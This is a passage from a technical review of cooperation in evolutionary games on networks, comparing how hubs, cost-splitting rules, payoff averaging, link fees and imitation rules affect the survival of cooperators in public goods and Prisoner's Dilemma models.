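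In the star with nine leaves, a cooperating hub now puts 0.1 into each of its ten groups, and a cooperating leaf puts 0.5 into each of its two. If everybody cooperates, the hub earns 4.06 and each leaf 0.22. Both earn less than under a fixed cost per game, where the hub earned 6 and each leaf 1.2, because the players contribute less in total.

The hub now does better relative to its leaves, though. A defecting hub with m cooperating leaves earns 0.48m, and a cooperating hub earns 0.48m − 0.264. The cost of cooperating has fallen to a tenth of what it was, while the income from each cooperating leaf has only halved. With one cooperating leaf, a cooperating hub earns 0.216 and the defecting leaves earn 0.176, so the leaves start to copy the hub. Under a fixed cost per game, this took five cooperating leaves.

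Perc and colleagues explain the effect by comparing the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector in the same group. When the cost of cooperating is a fixed c per game, the defector earns c more from that game than any cooperator. When each cooperator instead splits a fixed total cost c evenly among its groups, the defector's advantage is c divided by the number of groups the cooperator belongs to, which is very little for a hub.

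If no leaf cooperates, the two ways of charging lead to the same condition for the hub. Pacheco gives this condition for a cooperating hub in a star of Z players, where the leaves and their other neighbours all defect. In this report's notation, the hub earns more than its leaves if r is above g/(1 − 2/Z), where g is the size of the group that each leaf hosts. The threshold is 2.5 for the star with nine leaves, where g is 2, and 3.125 for a star of 50 whose leaves host groups of three. On the square lattice, where g and Z are both 5, it is 25/3, or about 8.33, which also follows from the lattice weights for a lone cooperator (5 for the cooperator and 2 for its neighbours). A lone cooperator therefore does best on a hub whose neighbours have few links.

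Linking two stars shows how much the way of charging matters for the spread of cooperation from one hub to the next. Suppose that each hub again has nine leaves, that the hubs are neighbours, and that r is 1.6. Everybody in the first star cooperates and everybody in the second defects:

| | Fixed cost per game | Fixed cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of the cooperating star earns | 5.00 | 3.94 |
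| Hub of the defecting star earns | 1.60 | 0.68 |
| The second hub, after switching to cooperation, earns | −1.91 | 0.36 |
| Its leaves, still defecting, then earn | 1.09 | 0.10 |

In both cases the defecting hub earns less than the cooperating hub and copies its strategy when it compares itself with that hub. Under a fixed cost per game, the converted hub earns more than its leaves only if r is above 2.2. Below that, it soon defects again, because nine of its ten neighbours are leaves and they earn more than it does. Under a fixed cost per person, it earns more than its leaves if r is above 1.27, and they follow it into cooperation. At r = 2.2, a leaf would already profit from contributing to its own group of two, so under a fixed cost per game cooperation spreads between these two stars only when the small groups no longer pose a dilemma.

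The star exaggerates some features of a real scale-free network. Its leaves can copy only the hub, and its small groups have two members. On the usual scale-free network, even the least connected players have two links and host groups of three.

### Two-player games on scale-free networks

Santos and Pacheco first tested the two-player game on Barabási–Albert networks in 2005. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2023) reports that they found these networks favour cooperation over a large range of payoffs. In a 2006 study, Santos and colleagues covered a wider set of games by fixing R = 1 and P = 0 and varying T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. Each network had 10,000 players with an average of four links, and half of the players started as cooperators. Players added up their earnings from all neighbours, then all updated their strategies at the same time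 by the rule described above. After 10,000 generations, Santos and colleagues averaged the share of cooperators over another 1,000. They did this 100 times for each setting, using ten networks of each type.

They compared four populations, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma (T above 1 and S below 0) they found the following:

| Population | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Everybody plays everybody | Cooperators die out |
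| Random network with small differences in degree | Cooperators resist defectors in part of the range |
| Scale-free network with randomly rearranged links | Cooperators and defectors coexist over a wider range |
| Barabási–Albert network | Cooperators dominate at every T up to 2 if S is close enough to 0, and survive at more negative S |

In the Snowdrift game, defectors disappeared from the Barabási–Albert network throughout the range. The results were the same with 100,000 players and with one-at-a-time updating. With only about 100 players, chance made the results less clear-cut.

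Cooperators survive over a far smaller range of temptation values on networks where every node has the same degree than on networks with hubs. Under the Fermi rule, they survive on the four-neighbour lattice only up to a temptation slightly above 1. Roca and colleagues used the same update rule as Santos and colleagues and found that lattices had little effect on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

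On a Barabási–Albert network, a high temptation T hardly reduces cooperation, but a strongly negative sucker's payoff S does. T affects what defectors earn, and most defectors have few links. At T = 2, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 8. A cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 25 + 25S, which is 25 at S = 0, 12.5 at S = −0.5 and nothing at S = −1. For a given share of defecting neighbours, the hub's total loss grows in proportion to its degree.

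This limits what the two-player results imply for the common pot. In a donation game, or in a pot split into two-player games, scaling the payoffs so that R = 1 and P = 0 gives S = 1 − T. For example, a two-player pot with r = 1.5 has T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. Temptation and loss rise together, so the wide range of T at S = 0 does not apply to these games.

To test whether it matters how hubs connect, Santos and colleagues took a scale-free Barabási–Albert network and repeatedly swapped the ends of randomly chosen pairs of links. Every player kept its degree, but the pattern of links became random. In the original network, the oldest players have the most links and tend to be linked to one another. Cooperators did better there than on the rearranged network, so degree alone does not fully explain the effect. On both networks, the many long-range links prevent the compact clusters that support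 cooperators on a grid. Santos and colleagues attribute the extra cooperation on the original network to the partial return of such clusters among the hubs.

The gain from hubs depends on the assumption that each additional link adds payoff at no extra cost. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* challenges this assumption, and *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* lists further objections, including averaged payoffs and other update rules. Under weak selection, *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio on scale-free networks than on lattices, unless hubs rarely update their strategies.

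### Group games on scale-free networks

In 2008, Santos and Pacheco, with Marta Santos, moved from two-player games to common pots. According to Pacheco's slides, a thousand players with four links on average played in the usual overlapping pots, and half of them cooperated at the start. The researchers ran many simulations on each network, covering regular and scale-free networks and both ways of charging cooperators.

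The result that drew the most attention came from games with a fixed cost per person. Perc and colleagues report that cooperation is viable on scale-free networks from r/G = 0.3, or r = 1.5 at the average group size G of five. This ratio is less than half of what cooperators need on lattices, which was 0.75 for the square lattice with overlapping pots. Cooperators took over the scale-free networks completely at values of r at which none survived on the regular ones.

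Every group on a Barabási–Albert network with m = 2 has at least three members, so at r = 1.5 a contributor gets back at most half of each unit contributed. No player therefore benefits directly from contributing. Cooperation survives because others copy the cooperating hubs.

With a fixed cost per game, the gain over regular networks was moderate. Pacheco's slides say that differences in the number and size of games are enough to increase cooperation, and *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) describes the effect as weaker than with a fixed cost per person. Perc and colleagues go further, writing that heterogeneity significantly promotes cooperation only when players split their contribution. The two linked stars suggest why the difference is so large. Cooperation can persist around a single hub under either cost rule, but at low r it spreads to other hubs only when the cost is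 per person.

On a regular network, the two rules differ only in scale. If everyone belongs to five groups, splitting one unit among them divides all earnings by five. This leaves the order of players' earnings unchanged and has the same effect as multiplying the noise K by five.

Later studies, reviewed by Perc and colleagues, varied the contributions and the payments directly. Cooperation declined when cooperators with more links contributed more, and it increased when those with few links contributed the most. Giving the players with the most links the largest share of each pot also favored cooperation. These results suggest that cooperation benefits when hubs earn a lot relative to what they contribute, as they do under a fixed cost per person.

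### The simplest pot on three networks

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation under the Distributed Prisoner's Dilemma*, Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco studied the smallest version of the game, in which each linked pair of players shares a pot. This game is a dilemma when r is between 1 and 2. They used 1,000 players with an average of four links each and the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. They tested regular networks, scale-free networks, and networks that grow like Barabási–Albert networks but link new players to existing ones with equal probability, so degrees vary less.

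With a fixed cost per game, defectors won on the regular network at every r between 1 and 2, cooperators could dominate on the scale-free network, and the third network fell in between. When each player's cost was split among their games, cooperation rose slightly on the third network and greatly on the scale-free one. Splitting the cost also helped cooperators on denser networks. At r = 1.8, cooperators with a fixed cost per game did well only where players had few links, but with a split cost they also survived on scale-free networks with much higher average numbers of links.

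Pinheiro and colleagues then measured, for each share of cooperators, whether the next change was more likely to add a cooperator or remove one. When they assigned strategies at random on a scale-free network, removal was more likely at every share, as in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. They repeated the measurement with arrangements in which every player had at least one neighbour with the same strategy, like those their simulations produced after some time. With a fixed cost per game, there was a critical share above which cooperators tended to increase. With a fixed cost per person, cooperators tended to increase at nearly every share. On regular networks, cooperators tended to decrease in both kinds of arrangement.

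On a star, the hub's advantage also depends on a first cooperating neighbour. At r = 1.6, a cooperating hub with no cooperating leaves earns less than its leaves, whether the cost is per person or fixed per game. With a cost per person, one cooperating leaf is enough to put the hub ahead, but with a fixed cost per game it needs many more.

### A direct comparison with the square lattice

Most studies of hubs use a random regular network or a ring for comparison. In *The public goods game on homogeneous and heterogeneous networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2007) instead compared the four-neighbour square lattice with a scale-free Barabási–Albert network of 4,000 players and average degree four. Players copied by the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 and paid a small charge for switching strategy. Each cooperator had one unit in total to contribute, as in the game with a fixed cost per person.

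They added a preference for certain group sizes. A cooperator divides its unit in proportion to (group size)^α. At α = 0, it gives the same to every group. Positive values direct more money to large groups and negative values to small ones. This changes how much of its own unit a cooperator gets back. Take again the player with two links, both to hubs with 29 neighbours, who belongs to one group of three and two of 30:

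| α | Share given to the player's own group | Returned to the player per unit | Contributing pays if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 0.327r | 3.05 |
| −1 | 83% | 0.283r | 3.53 |
| 0 | 33% | 0.133r | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.048r | 21 |

Huang and colleagues average the last column over all players and call the result the effective group size, because in a well-mixed population a player gains by contributing when r exceeds the group size.

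Defectors disappeared at a much smaller r on the scale-free network than on the square lattice. Cooperators did better when α was lower, which meant they put more money into small groups. A scale-free network of 1,000 players ended with 68 per cent cooperators at r = 1.6 and α = 0, while the two strategies still coexisted on the lattice at r = 3.8.

Huang and colleagues explain some of the differences in cooperation by the effective group size, which is below the lattice's five when α is negative and above it when α is positive. This accounts for the differences between values of α, but not for the advantage of the scale-free network at α = 0, where the effective group size is about the same as on the lattice. The distribution of strategies suggests that hubs explain this advantage. In the run with 68 per cent cooperators, nearly all hubs cooperated, and the defectors were all players with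 few links. Over 25,000 generations, hubs also changed strategy much less often than other players.

This comparison does not exactly match the thresholds from earlier sections, because lattice players divide one unit among five groups and so earn a fifth of the usual amount. Huang and colleagues' K = 0.1 therefore corresponds to K = 0.5 in the game with a fixed cost per game. The noise level alone cannot explain the difference between 1.6 and 3.8, because the threshold for cooperators on the lattice is 3.74 at an intermediate strength of selection and above 25/7, or 3.57, without noise.

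### The core of permanent cooperators

The average share of cooperators does not show whether the same players always cooperate. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues followed individual players in the weak two-player game on networks of 4,000 players with four links each on average. They compared Barabási–Albert networks with Erdős–Rényi networks, where degrees differ only moderately. After at least 5,000 generations, they recorded another 10,000 and sorted players into those who always cooperated, those who always defected and those who switched. They averaged the results over at least 1,000 networks and starting positions.

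Over a wide range of b, players who kept switching between cooperation and defection formed the largest class. Permanent cooperators always formed a single connected cluster that included the hubs on the scale-free networks, but usually formed several separate clusters on the Erdős–Rényi networks. Permanent defectors were scattered over several clusters on the scale-free networks, while on the Erdős–Rényi networks their clusters merged into one as b rose.

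Permanent cooperators and permanent defectors are never neighbours, because one would eventually copy the other. Players who switch strategies always lie between them. A cooperator in the core with n cooperating neighbours earns n, and a neighbouring defector with q cooperating neighbours earns bq. The core is stable as long as no neighbouring defector has more than n/b cooperating neighbours. At b = 2, a hub with 40 cooperating neighbours is safe from any defector with 20 or fewer, which means nearly everyone on the network. A core member with two cooperating neighbours is vulnerable to any neighbouring defector that also has two. As b rises, the core shrinks from the outside inwards and loses its hubs last.

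Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues give two reasons why a single core is more durable. First, fewer of its members have a neighbour who keeps switching strategy, so defectors have fewer places from which to invade. Second, core members need several links to one another, which requires closed loops. Scale-free networks have more short loops than Erdős–Rényi networks of the same size, and the hubs join these loops together. In the simulations, a core existed in every run on scale-free networks, even when b was above 2. On Erdős–Rényi networks, the chance of finding one fell below 1 at an intermediate b and dropped suddenly to zero at b = 2.

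Whether hubs help cooperation depends on the temptation to defect, b. At low b, the Erdős–Rényi networks had more permanent cooperators than the scale-free networks, and the scale-free networks had more only at moderate b.

Poncela and colleagues repeated the analysis with different initial shares of cooperators. On scale-free networks, the core remained a single cluster and its size depended little on the initial share. On Erdős–Rényi networks, cooperators needed a minimum initial share to survive, which depended on b. On scale-free networks, some cooperation persisted from any initial share above zero, throughout the range of b in which both strategies can coexist. By contrast, cooperators who start at 10 per cent on the square lattice can disappear because they lack large enough blocks. The favourable positions on a scale-free network exist from the start, so a few cooperators need only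 reach one of them.

Poncela and colleagues also note that cooperators do clearly better on Erdős–Rényi networks than on random regular ones. Even small differences in degree therefore have an effect, consistent with Santos and colleagues' result for their mildly unequal network.

### Links between hubs

Whether permanent cooperators form a single core depends on how the hubs connect. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (2009) tested scale-free networks with random links instead of Barabási–Albert networks. Players with high degree were still the most likely to cooperate. But some runs had more than one cluster of permanent cooperators, the share of permanent cooperators was extremely low, and most players kept switching between cooperation and defection. This is consistent with Santos and colleagues' finding that cooperation was lower after they rearranged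 the links.

More links between hubs do not always help cooperation. In a study reviewed by Perc and colleagues, Rong and Wu varied which players were linked in the common-pot game. Cooperation became harder when players linked mostly to others of similar degree, while cooperators survived at lower r when players with many links connected mainly to players with few.

The two findings come from different games, but they are compatible. A hub needs many neighbours with few links, because these neighbours supply its payoff and copy its strategy. It also needs a link to at least one other hub for cooperation to spread between hubs. Barabási–Albert networks have both kinds of connection. In a network where hubs link mainly to other hubs, players on the periphery have no cooperator with a high payoff to copy.

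Another study in the review, by Rong and colleagues, found that triangles help cooperators on scale-free networks in the common-pot game by making compact clusters easier to form and maintain. Clusters therefore support cooperators on scale-free networks as well as on grids. On a grid, the cooperators inside a block protect those at its border, and on a scale-free network the hubs protect the players linked to them.

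### When groups are not neighbourhoods

The usual construction, in which each player hosts a group with all its neighbours, puts a hub with 50 neighbours at the centre of a group of 51. Perc and colleagues call this unrealistic for many networks, such as those of scientists who write papers together. Some scientists have a great many co-authors, but most papers have a similarly small number of authors.

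In one example, six people work in four groups, and one person belongs to all four. If a modeller records only who has worked with whom, the result is a star-like network with that person in the middle. Rebuilding the groups from this network produces six groups instead of four, with 6, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 members. The largest contains everybody, although the six never all worked together.

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues studied the game on a record of the actual groups in a collaboration network and on the network of contacts derived from that record. Cooperation was higher with the actual groups, under both ways of charging cooperators and every update rule they tested. They also compared two populations with the same group structure, one where the number of contacts per person followed a power law and one where it varied little. The group structure determined the level of cooperation, and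 the power law did not give cooperators the advantage reported in 2008.

The 2008 result therefore depends partly on the large, heavily overlapping groups that the usual construction creates around hubs. Perc and colleagues draw this conclusion from Peña and Rochat's finding that the overlap between groups is a key factor for cooperation. A hub that belongs to many small teams still plays often and can still earn more than its neighbours, but it does not host a large pot to which they all contribute.

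## How payoffs are counted and who copies whom

In the simulations where hubs help cooperation, players add up the earnings from all their games and keep their links at no charge. Group sizes vary as widely as the players' numbers of links, and players share pots with people they cannot copy. Researchers have changed each of these assumptions, and the advantage of scale-free networks often shrinks or disappears.

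Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, rebuilt Santos and Pacheco's two-player model with 10,000 players on a Barabási–Albert network with about four links each. In their baseline, T = 1.1875, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1875, which is equivalent to a pot shared by two players at r = 1.73. Half of the players start as cooperators, and nearly everyone cooperates after a few thousand rounds. They then changed one assumption at a time. In the first two runs below they also used a slightly different copying rule, which they say leaves the results qualitatively the same:

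| Change to the baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Players average their earnings over their games | Cooperation soon falls to very low values |
| Players play one random neighbour per round | Everybody defects after a few rounds |
| Every game costs each player 0.25 | Clearly less cooperation |
| Players choose at random 1 per cent of the time | About half cooperate |
| T = 1.375 and S = −0.375 (r = 1.57) | Everybody defects within a few hundred rounds |
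| 20 per cent start as cooperators | Very little cooperation |
| 10 per cent start as cooperators | No cooperation in most runs |

These are mostly single runs described as representative, so the table shows the direction of each effect better than its size. The last two rows differ from Poncela and colleagues' finding that cooperators on scale-free networks can survive from any initial share. Their study used the weak game, in which a cooperator loses nothing when its partner defects.

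### Averaged earnings

Suppose the temptation to defect is 1.5 in the weak game. A cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 25 in total, while a defector with two links, both to cooperators, earns 3. Averaged over their games, the hub earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5. No cooperator can average more than 1, however many links it has, so a defector whose neighbours all cooperate has a higher average than any cooperating hub it is linked to. Santos and Pacheco pointed out in 2006 that dividing earnings by the number of games affects their results.

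Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, studied the steps between the two ways of counting. They gave each player the payoff

α × (total earnings) + (1 − α) × (total earnings ÷ number of links),

so α = 1 means accumulated payoffs and α = 0 means averaged payoffs. They used the weak game on Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 to 50,000 players with four links on average, and updated the players one at a time. At α = 1, cooperators dominated at every temptation between 1 and 2. Cooperation fell steadily as α fell, and at α = 0 cooperators practically died out at temptations above 1.2, much as they do when everyone has the same number of neighbours.

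At a temptation of 1.5, as α fell, cooperation declined first among players with few links, then among those with a moderate number, and among the hubs only when α was close to zero. The example above suggests why. The cooperating hub outscores the two-link defector when 25α + 0.5(1 − α) > 3α + 1.5(1 − α), which is true for any α above 1/23, or about 0.04, so a small weight on total earnings is enough to keep a large hub ahead.

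Strategies spread from players with many links to players with few at every α above zero, and the direction reversed at α = 0. But when α was close to zero, hubs changed strategy far more often than at larger values. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that cooperators could still take over the hubs but not hold them long enough to spread cooperation from there.

Neither way of counting suits every situation. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, note that averaging makes sense if people have limited time, since someone with 50 acquaintances probably sees each of them less often than someone with five. But people with many contacts have managed to establish and keep them, and adding up payoffs gives them credit for interacting with more people.

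Cooperation can also return with averaged payoffs if hubs have another advantage. In *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008), averaging removed the benefit of scale-free networks, but limiting how readily players pass on their strategy restored cooperation at every value of the temptation to defect. The limits were inversely proportional to a player's number of links, so hubs spread their strategies more easily than others, even though they no longer earned more.

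### A fee for every link

Summing payoffs over all of a player's games favours hubs only if the average payoff per game is positive. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Naoki Masuda subtracted h from every payoff to represent the cost of maintaining a contact. In the weak game the payoffs become 1 − h for mutual cooperation, T − h for a defector who meets a cooperator, and −h in the other two cases. The differences between payoffs stay the same, so the dilemma is unchanged. If everyone has eight neighbours, every player's total falls by 8h, so the differences between totals don't change either.

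On a scale-free network, a player with k links who earns e per game before the fee h has a total of k(e − h). More links raise this total when e is above h and lower it when e is below h. In the earlier example, the hub earns 25 − 50h and the two-link defector earns 3 − 2h, so the hub earns less than the defector once h exceeds about 0.46. At h = 1, the hub's total is −25 and the defector's is 1.

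Masuda compared Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 players with random regular networks of the same size. The average number of links was eight in both, half of the players started as cooperators, and a run lasted 5,000 generations. The temptations at which the scale-free network had more cooperators than the regular one depended on the fee:

| Fee h per game | Where the scale-free network had more cooperators |
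|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Over a wide range of temptations, as without a fee |
| 0.3 | Only for T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | Only for T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

The reward for mutual cooperation is 1, so a fee of about a quarter of that reward began to erode the hubs' advantage. From about this point, players with more links earned less, hubs switched strategy more often than other players, and strategies spread to the hubs from players with few links. The turning point in the simulations is below the example's 0.46, probably because fewer than half of a hub's neighbours still cooperate once defection has spread.

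At fees of about 2 or more, the scale-free network again seemed to have more cooperators, about half of the population at every level of temptation. This result is misleading because players with few links lost the least and so kept their initial strategies, some for more than 300,000 generations. Masuda expects the share of cooperators to fall if the runs continue long enough.

The fee also matters for common pots. Take again the star with nine leaves, r = 1.6 and a contribution of 1, and charge every player f for each group it belongs to. The hub belongs to ten groups and each leaf to two, so the hub's lead over a leaf shrinks by 8f. The table gives the fee at which a cooperating hub stops earning more than its defecting leaves:

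| Cooperating leaves | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per game | No lead | No lead | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Fixed cost per person | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.205 | 0.305 | 0.355 |

A hub with five cooperating leaves loses its lead when the fixed fee per game is only 5 per cent of its contribution to each group. Splitting a single contribution among all its groups lets the hub keep its lead at higher fees, but with one cooperating leaf even a tiny fee eliminates the lead.

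Luthi and colleagues prove a more general result, that adding a constant to every payoff changes which strategy spreads when players accumulate payoffs on an irregular network, although it does not in a well-mixed population. If every payoff rises by a constant β, a player with k links gains βk, so the gap between two players' total payoffs changes by β times the difference in their numbers of links.

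They tested this with the Snowdrift game on networks of 4,900 players with an average of four links. When they subtracted 1 from every payoff, the scale-free network had less cooperation than the square lattice. When they added 1, it had not much more cooperation than an Erdős–Rényi network, and its outcomes varied widely between runs. A bonus probably removes the advantage of cooperating hubs for a different reason than a fee does. A defecting hub normally earns little once its neighbours copy it, but with a bonus of 1 per game, a hub with 50 defecting neighbours still earns 50.

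Luthi and colleagues subtract from each game's payoff the amount a player can guarantee itself, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is P, the payoff for mutual defection. Adding a constant to all payoffs then no longer changes the result, and hubs can still earn more than others. With R = 1, S = 0, T between 1 and 2, and P between 0 and 1, cooperation on the scale-free network was lower than with ordinary accumulated payoffs but higher than with averaged payoffs.

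This deals with the arbitrary zero point, but it does not answer the objection about costly links. When P is 0, as in the weak game, the remedy subtracts nothing and leaves the ordinary accumulated payoffs. In the common-pot game, a group without contributors also yields 0. Both models therefore assume that a player loses nothing by belonging to a group of defectors. If membership takes time or money even when nobody contributes, that loss is a real part of the payoff, and subtracting it would be a mistake.

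Luthi and colleagues also criticise the copying rule in most studies of hubs, which divides the difference in earnings by the larger of the two players' degrees. Suppose a cooperator in the weak game has only defecting neighbours, each with three cooperating neighbours. When its turn comes, the cooperator is certain to switch if it has three neighbours, but the probability falls to 1/2 with six and 6 per cent with 50, even though having more defecting neighbours leaves it worse placed. They propose dividing instead by the largest possible difference between the two players' earnings, which would make the switch certain in all three cases. The older rule therefore protects cooperating hubs for reasons unrelated to their earnings.

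### Groups too small to be a dilemma

A player gains by contributing in any group with fewer than r members, so on an irregular network some groups may not be dilemmas even though r divided by the average group size is below 1. In a Barabási–Albert network in which each new player brings two links, the average group has five members and the smallest has three. At r = 3.5, r/G is 0.7, but a contributor to a group of three gets back 1.17 units for each unit contributed. In a large network of this kind, half of the players have only two links, so half of the groups have three members.

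The average contribution still returns r divided by the average group size. If everyone contributes one unit to each of their groups, each member of a group of size g gets back r/g from its own unit, and these returns add up to r per group. The network has as many groups as players and five times as many memberships, so the average unit returns r/5 to its contributor. The many small groups return more per unit, but they have few members each, and units that go into large groups return very little.

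A player gains overall by contributing if the average of r/g over its groups is above 1, under either cost rule. No player gains by contributing when r is below 3. A player with two links needs a higher r, because the two players it joined already had at least two links each and so now have at least three. Its groups therefore have at least three, four and four members, so r must be above 3/(1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 3.6. At r = 3.75, where cooperators first survive on the random regular network, a two-link player gains only if both its neighbours have exactly three links. Hubs can have a lower threshold, close to 3 if nearly all their neighbours have only two links.

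The small groups therefore cannot explain the main result from 2008, in which cooperators with a fixed cost per person survived from r = 1.5 upward. They might explain some of the cooperation between r = 3 and the thresholds of about 3.75 for regular networks. But players copy whoever earns more, and a defector earns more from any group than the cooperators in it. Defectors can therefore survive even where contributing raises a player's own payoff, as they do on the square lattice above r = 5.

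### Copying everyone who shares a pot

Across all its games, a player on the square lattice plays with 12 others but can copy only four of them. Peña and Rochat tested whether this difference matters by separating the players that a player plays with from those it can copy.

They describe the population with two layers, one of players and one of groups, and a link between the layers means that the player belongs to that group. Groups then need not correspond to neighbourhoods, and there can be more or fewer groups than players. A separate network specifies who can copy whom. The usual model takes the original links for this purpose. In the alternative, a player can copy anyone with whom it shares at least one group. Peña and Rochat tried three versions of this alternative, in which players choose whom to copy

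- with equal probability for everyone they share a group with,
- in proportion to the number of groups they share, or
- in the same way, but with small groups counting for more.

The main simulations had 512 players, with four links each on average, and used the usual overlapping pots. The share of cooperators was averaged over 2,000 generations after an initial 100,000, with 1,000 runs per setting.

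On a ring with four links per player, copying everyone raised cooperation slightly but consistently. The reason is visible at a border between a stretch of defectors and a stretch of cooperators. At r = 3 the players earn:

| Position, counted from the border | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Cooperators | 4.0 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 9.4 |

Players copy richer neighbours with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. If players can copy only their two nearest neighbours on each side, the defector at the border has one richer cooperator to copy, with a lead of 0.4. The cooperator at the border has one richer defector to copy, with a lead of 2.0, so defectors tend to advance. If players can copy everyone within four steps, the defector has three richer cooperators to copy, with leads of 0.4, 2.2 and 3.4, while the cooperator still has only one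 richer defector, so cooperators tend to advance. For this border, Peña and Rochat calculate that the threshold falls from r/G = 5/7 to 1/2, or from r = 3.57 to r = 2.5. The threshold fell much less in the simulations.

On Barabási–Albert networks, letting players copy anyone they shared a group with reduced cooperation under both cost rules. Cooperation was highest with the usual copying network, lower when small groups counted for more, lower still when copying depended on the number of shared groups, and lowest when players were equally likely to copy anyone they shared a group with. Peña and Rochat conclude that the larger copying neighbourhoods effectively cancel the advantage of unequal networks.

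In the usual model on a star, leaves can copy only the hub. If they can copy everyone in the hub's group, they can also copy one another. All leaves receive the same amount from the hub's pot, so when each cooperator's total contribution is fixed, two leaves differ only in what they contribute and what they get from their own pair. A cooperating leaf contributes 1 in total, half of it to its own pair, and gets r/4 back from that half. A defecting leaf therefore earns more whenever r is below 4, and other leaves copy it. Leaves that had copied the cooperating hub then have to copy it again before everybody cooperates. In a star of ten players at r = 2.8, the time until everybody cooperates can become extremely long, depending on how often leaves copy each other.

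Letting players copy everyone they play with can also stop cooperation from spreading between stars. Peña and Rochat linked the hubs of two stars, one larger than the other, and set r = 1.3 with a fixed cost per person. At the start, everyone cooperated except the hub of the smaller star. When players copied along the original links, the defecting hub's leaves copied it, its payoff fell, and it switched to copying the cooperating hub. Its leaves then did the same. When players could copy everyone they played with, defection spread directly from one star to the other and took over. Cooperators still won in the version where small groups count for more, but only if the defecting hub's star was small enough compared with the other one.

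Some studies in the review by Perc and colleagues show a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues let players choose whom to copy according to how many links each candidate had, and cooperation was highest when the chance of being copied was proportional to that number. Another study divided the population into modules, and each player played one game within its module and another with the whole population. Cooperators did best when players often copied members of other modules and rarely copied members of their own. Within a single group, a defector always earns more than a cooperator, so copying inside the group favours defection.

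Perc and colleagues treat who imitates whom as a modelling choice that depends on the system. In a yeast colony, for example, it would depend on the positions of the cells and the speed of the chemical processes involved. Among people, either version can be realistic. Members of a large association may see only how well their close friends do, while the partners in a small firm can usually see how all the others are doing.

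### Unequal players and unequal groups

In the usual construction, players who belong to many groups also host large ones, so two kinds of inequality always come together. Peña and Rochat used their two layers to vary them separately. They gave every player five groups or took the numbers from a Barabási–Albert network, did the same for group sizes, and then joined players to groups at random. The averages were always five, and players could copy everyone in their groups, with small groups counting for more. Cooperators survived from these values of r/G:

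| Groups per player | Players per group | Fixed cost per game | Fixed cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Equal | Unequal | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The cost rules give the same result in the first two rows because everyone belongs to five groups.

Unequal groups alone lowered the threshold from r = 3.5 to r = 3, the point at which contributing starts to raise a player's own payoff in the smallest groups. In the simulations, cooperators also gathered in small groups and defectors in large ones, which fits the calculation above. At r/G above about 0.85, however, the population with unequal groups had fewer cooperators than the one with equal groups, and defectors survived even at r/G = 1.2.

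Inequality between players made a larger difference. In the last row every group has five members, so contributing lowers a player's own payoff whenever r is below 5. Cooperators still survived from r = 2.75 with a fixed cost per game and from r = 2.25 with a fixed cost per person. Small groups without a dilemma cannot have produced this. Adding the other kind of inequality raised cooperation only slightly, so most of the gain in these simulations comes from some players taking part in many more games than others.

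Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, had reached a less favourable conclusion about unequal players. They also gave every group the same size, either three, four or five players. The population grew from one group to 5,000 players, and each new player founded another group by choosing its partners. In one version, new players chose partners at random, so the number of groups per player varied moderately. In the other, they favoured players who already belonged to many groups, which produced a few hubs with very many groups. Everyone could copy anyone they shared a group with.

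With a fixed cost per game, cooperators appeared at r/G of about 0.5 in both versions. Above this point, cooperation rose steeply in the population with moderate variation and no large hubs, but only slowly in the one with hubs, especially in groups of four and five. Without large hubs, every run ended in all cooperators or all defectors. With hubs, some runs ended in full cooperation and others in a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors.

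Under a fixed cost per person, the threshold with hubs dropped to about 0.2 while the other population stayed at 0.5. In groups of three, r/G = 0.2 means r = 0.6, so the pot loses 40 per cent of what players put in, and the players as a whole would be better off if nobody contributed. Cooperation can still spread because hubs profit from it. Suppose a cooperating hub belongs to 20 groups of three, and its 40 partners all cooperate and belong to two groups each. The hub contributes 1 in total and ends up with 3.2. If its partners' other groups also consist of cooperators with two groups each, every partner ends up with −0.49. The partners copy the hub because it earns more, but this leaves them with less than the 0 they would get if everyone defected.

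The update rule mattered too. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other rules:

| Update rule | Fixed cost per game | Fixed cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random partner if it earns more, with a probability proportional to the lead | More cooperation without large hubs | Earlier start with hubs, but less cooperation at high r in groups of four and five |
| Copy any partner, with a probability proportional to its earnings | No difference | Slightly earlier start with hubs |
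| Copy the highest-earning partner | Full cooperation sooner without large hubs | Cooperation from r near 0 with hubs, but full cooperation much later |

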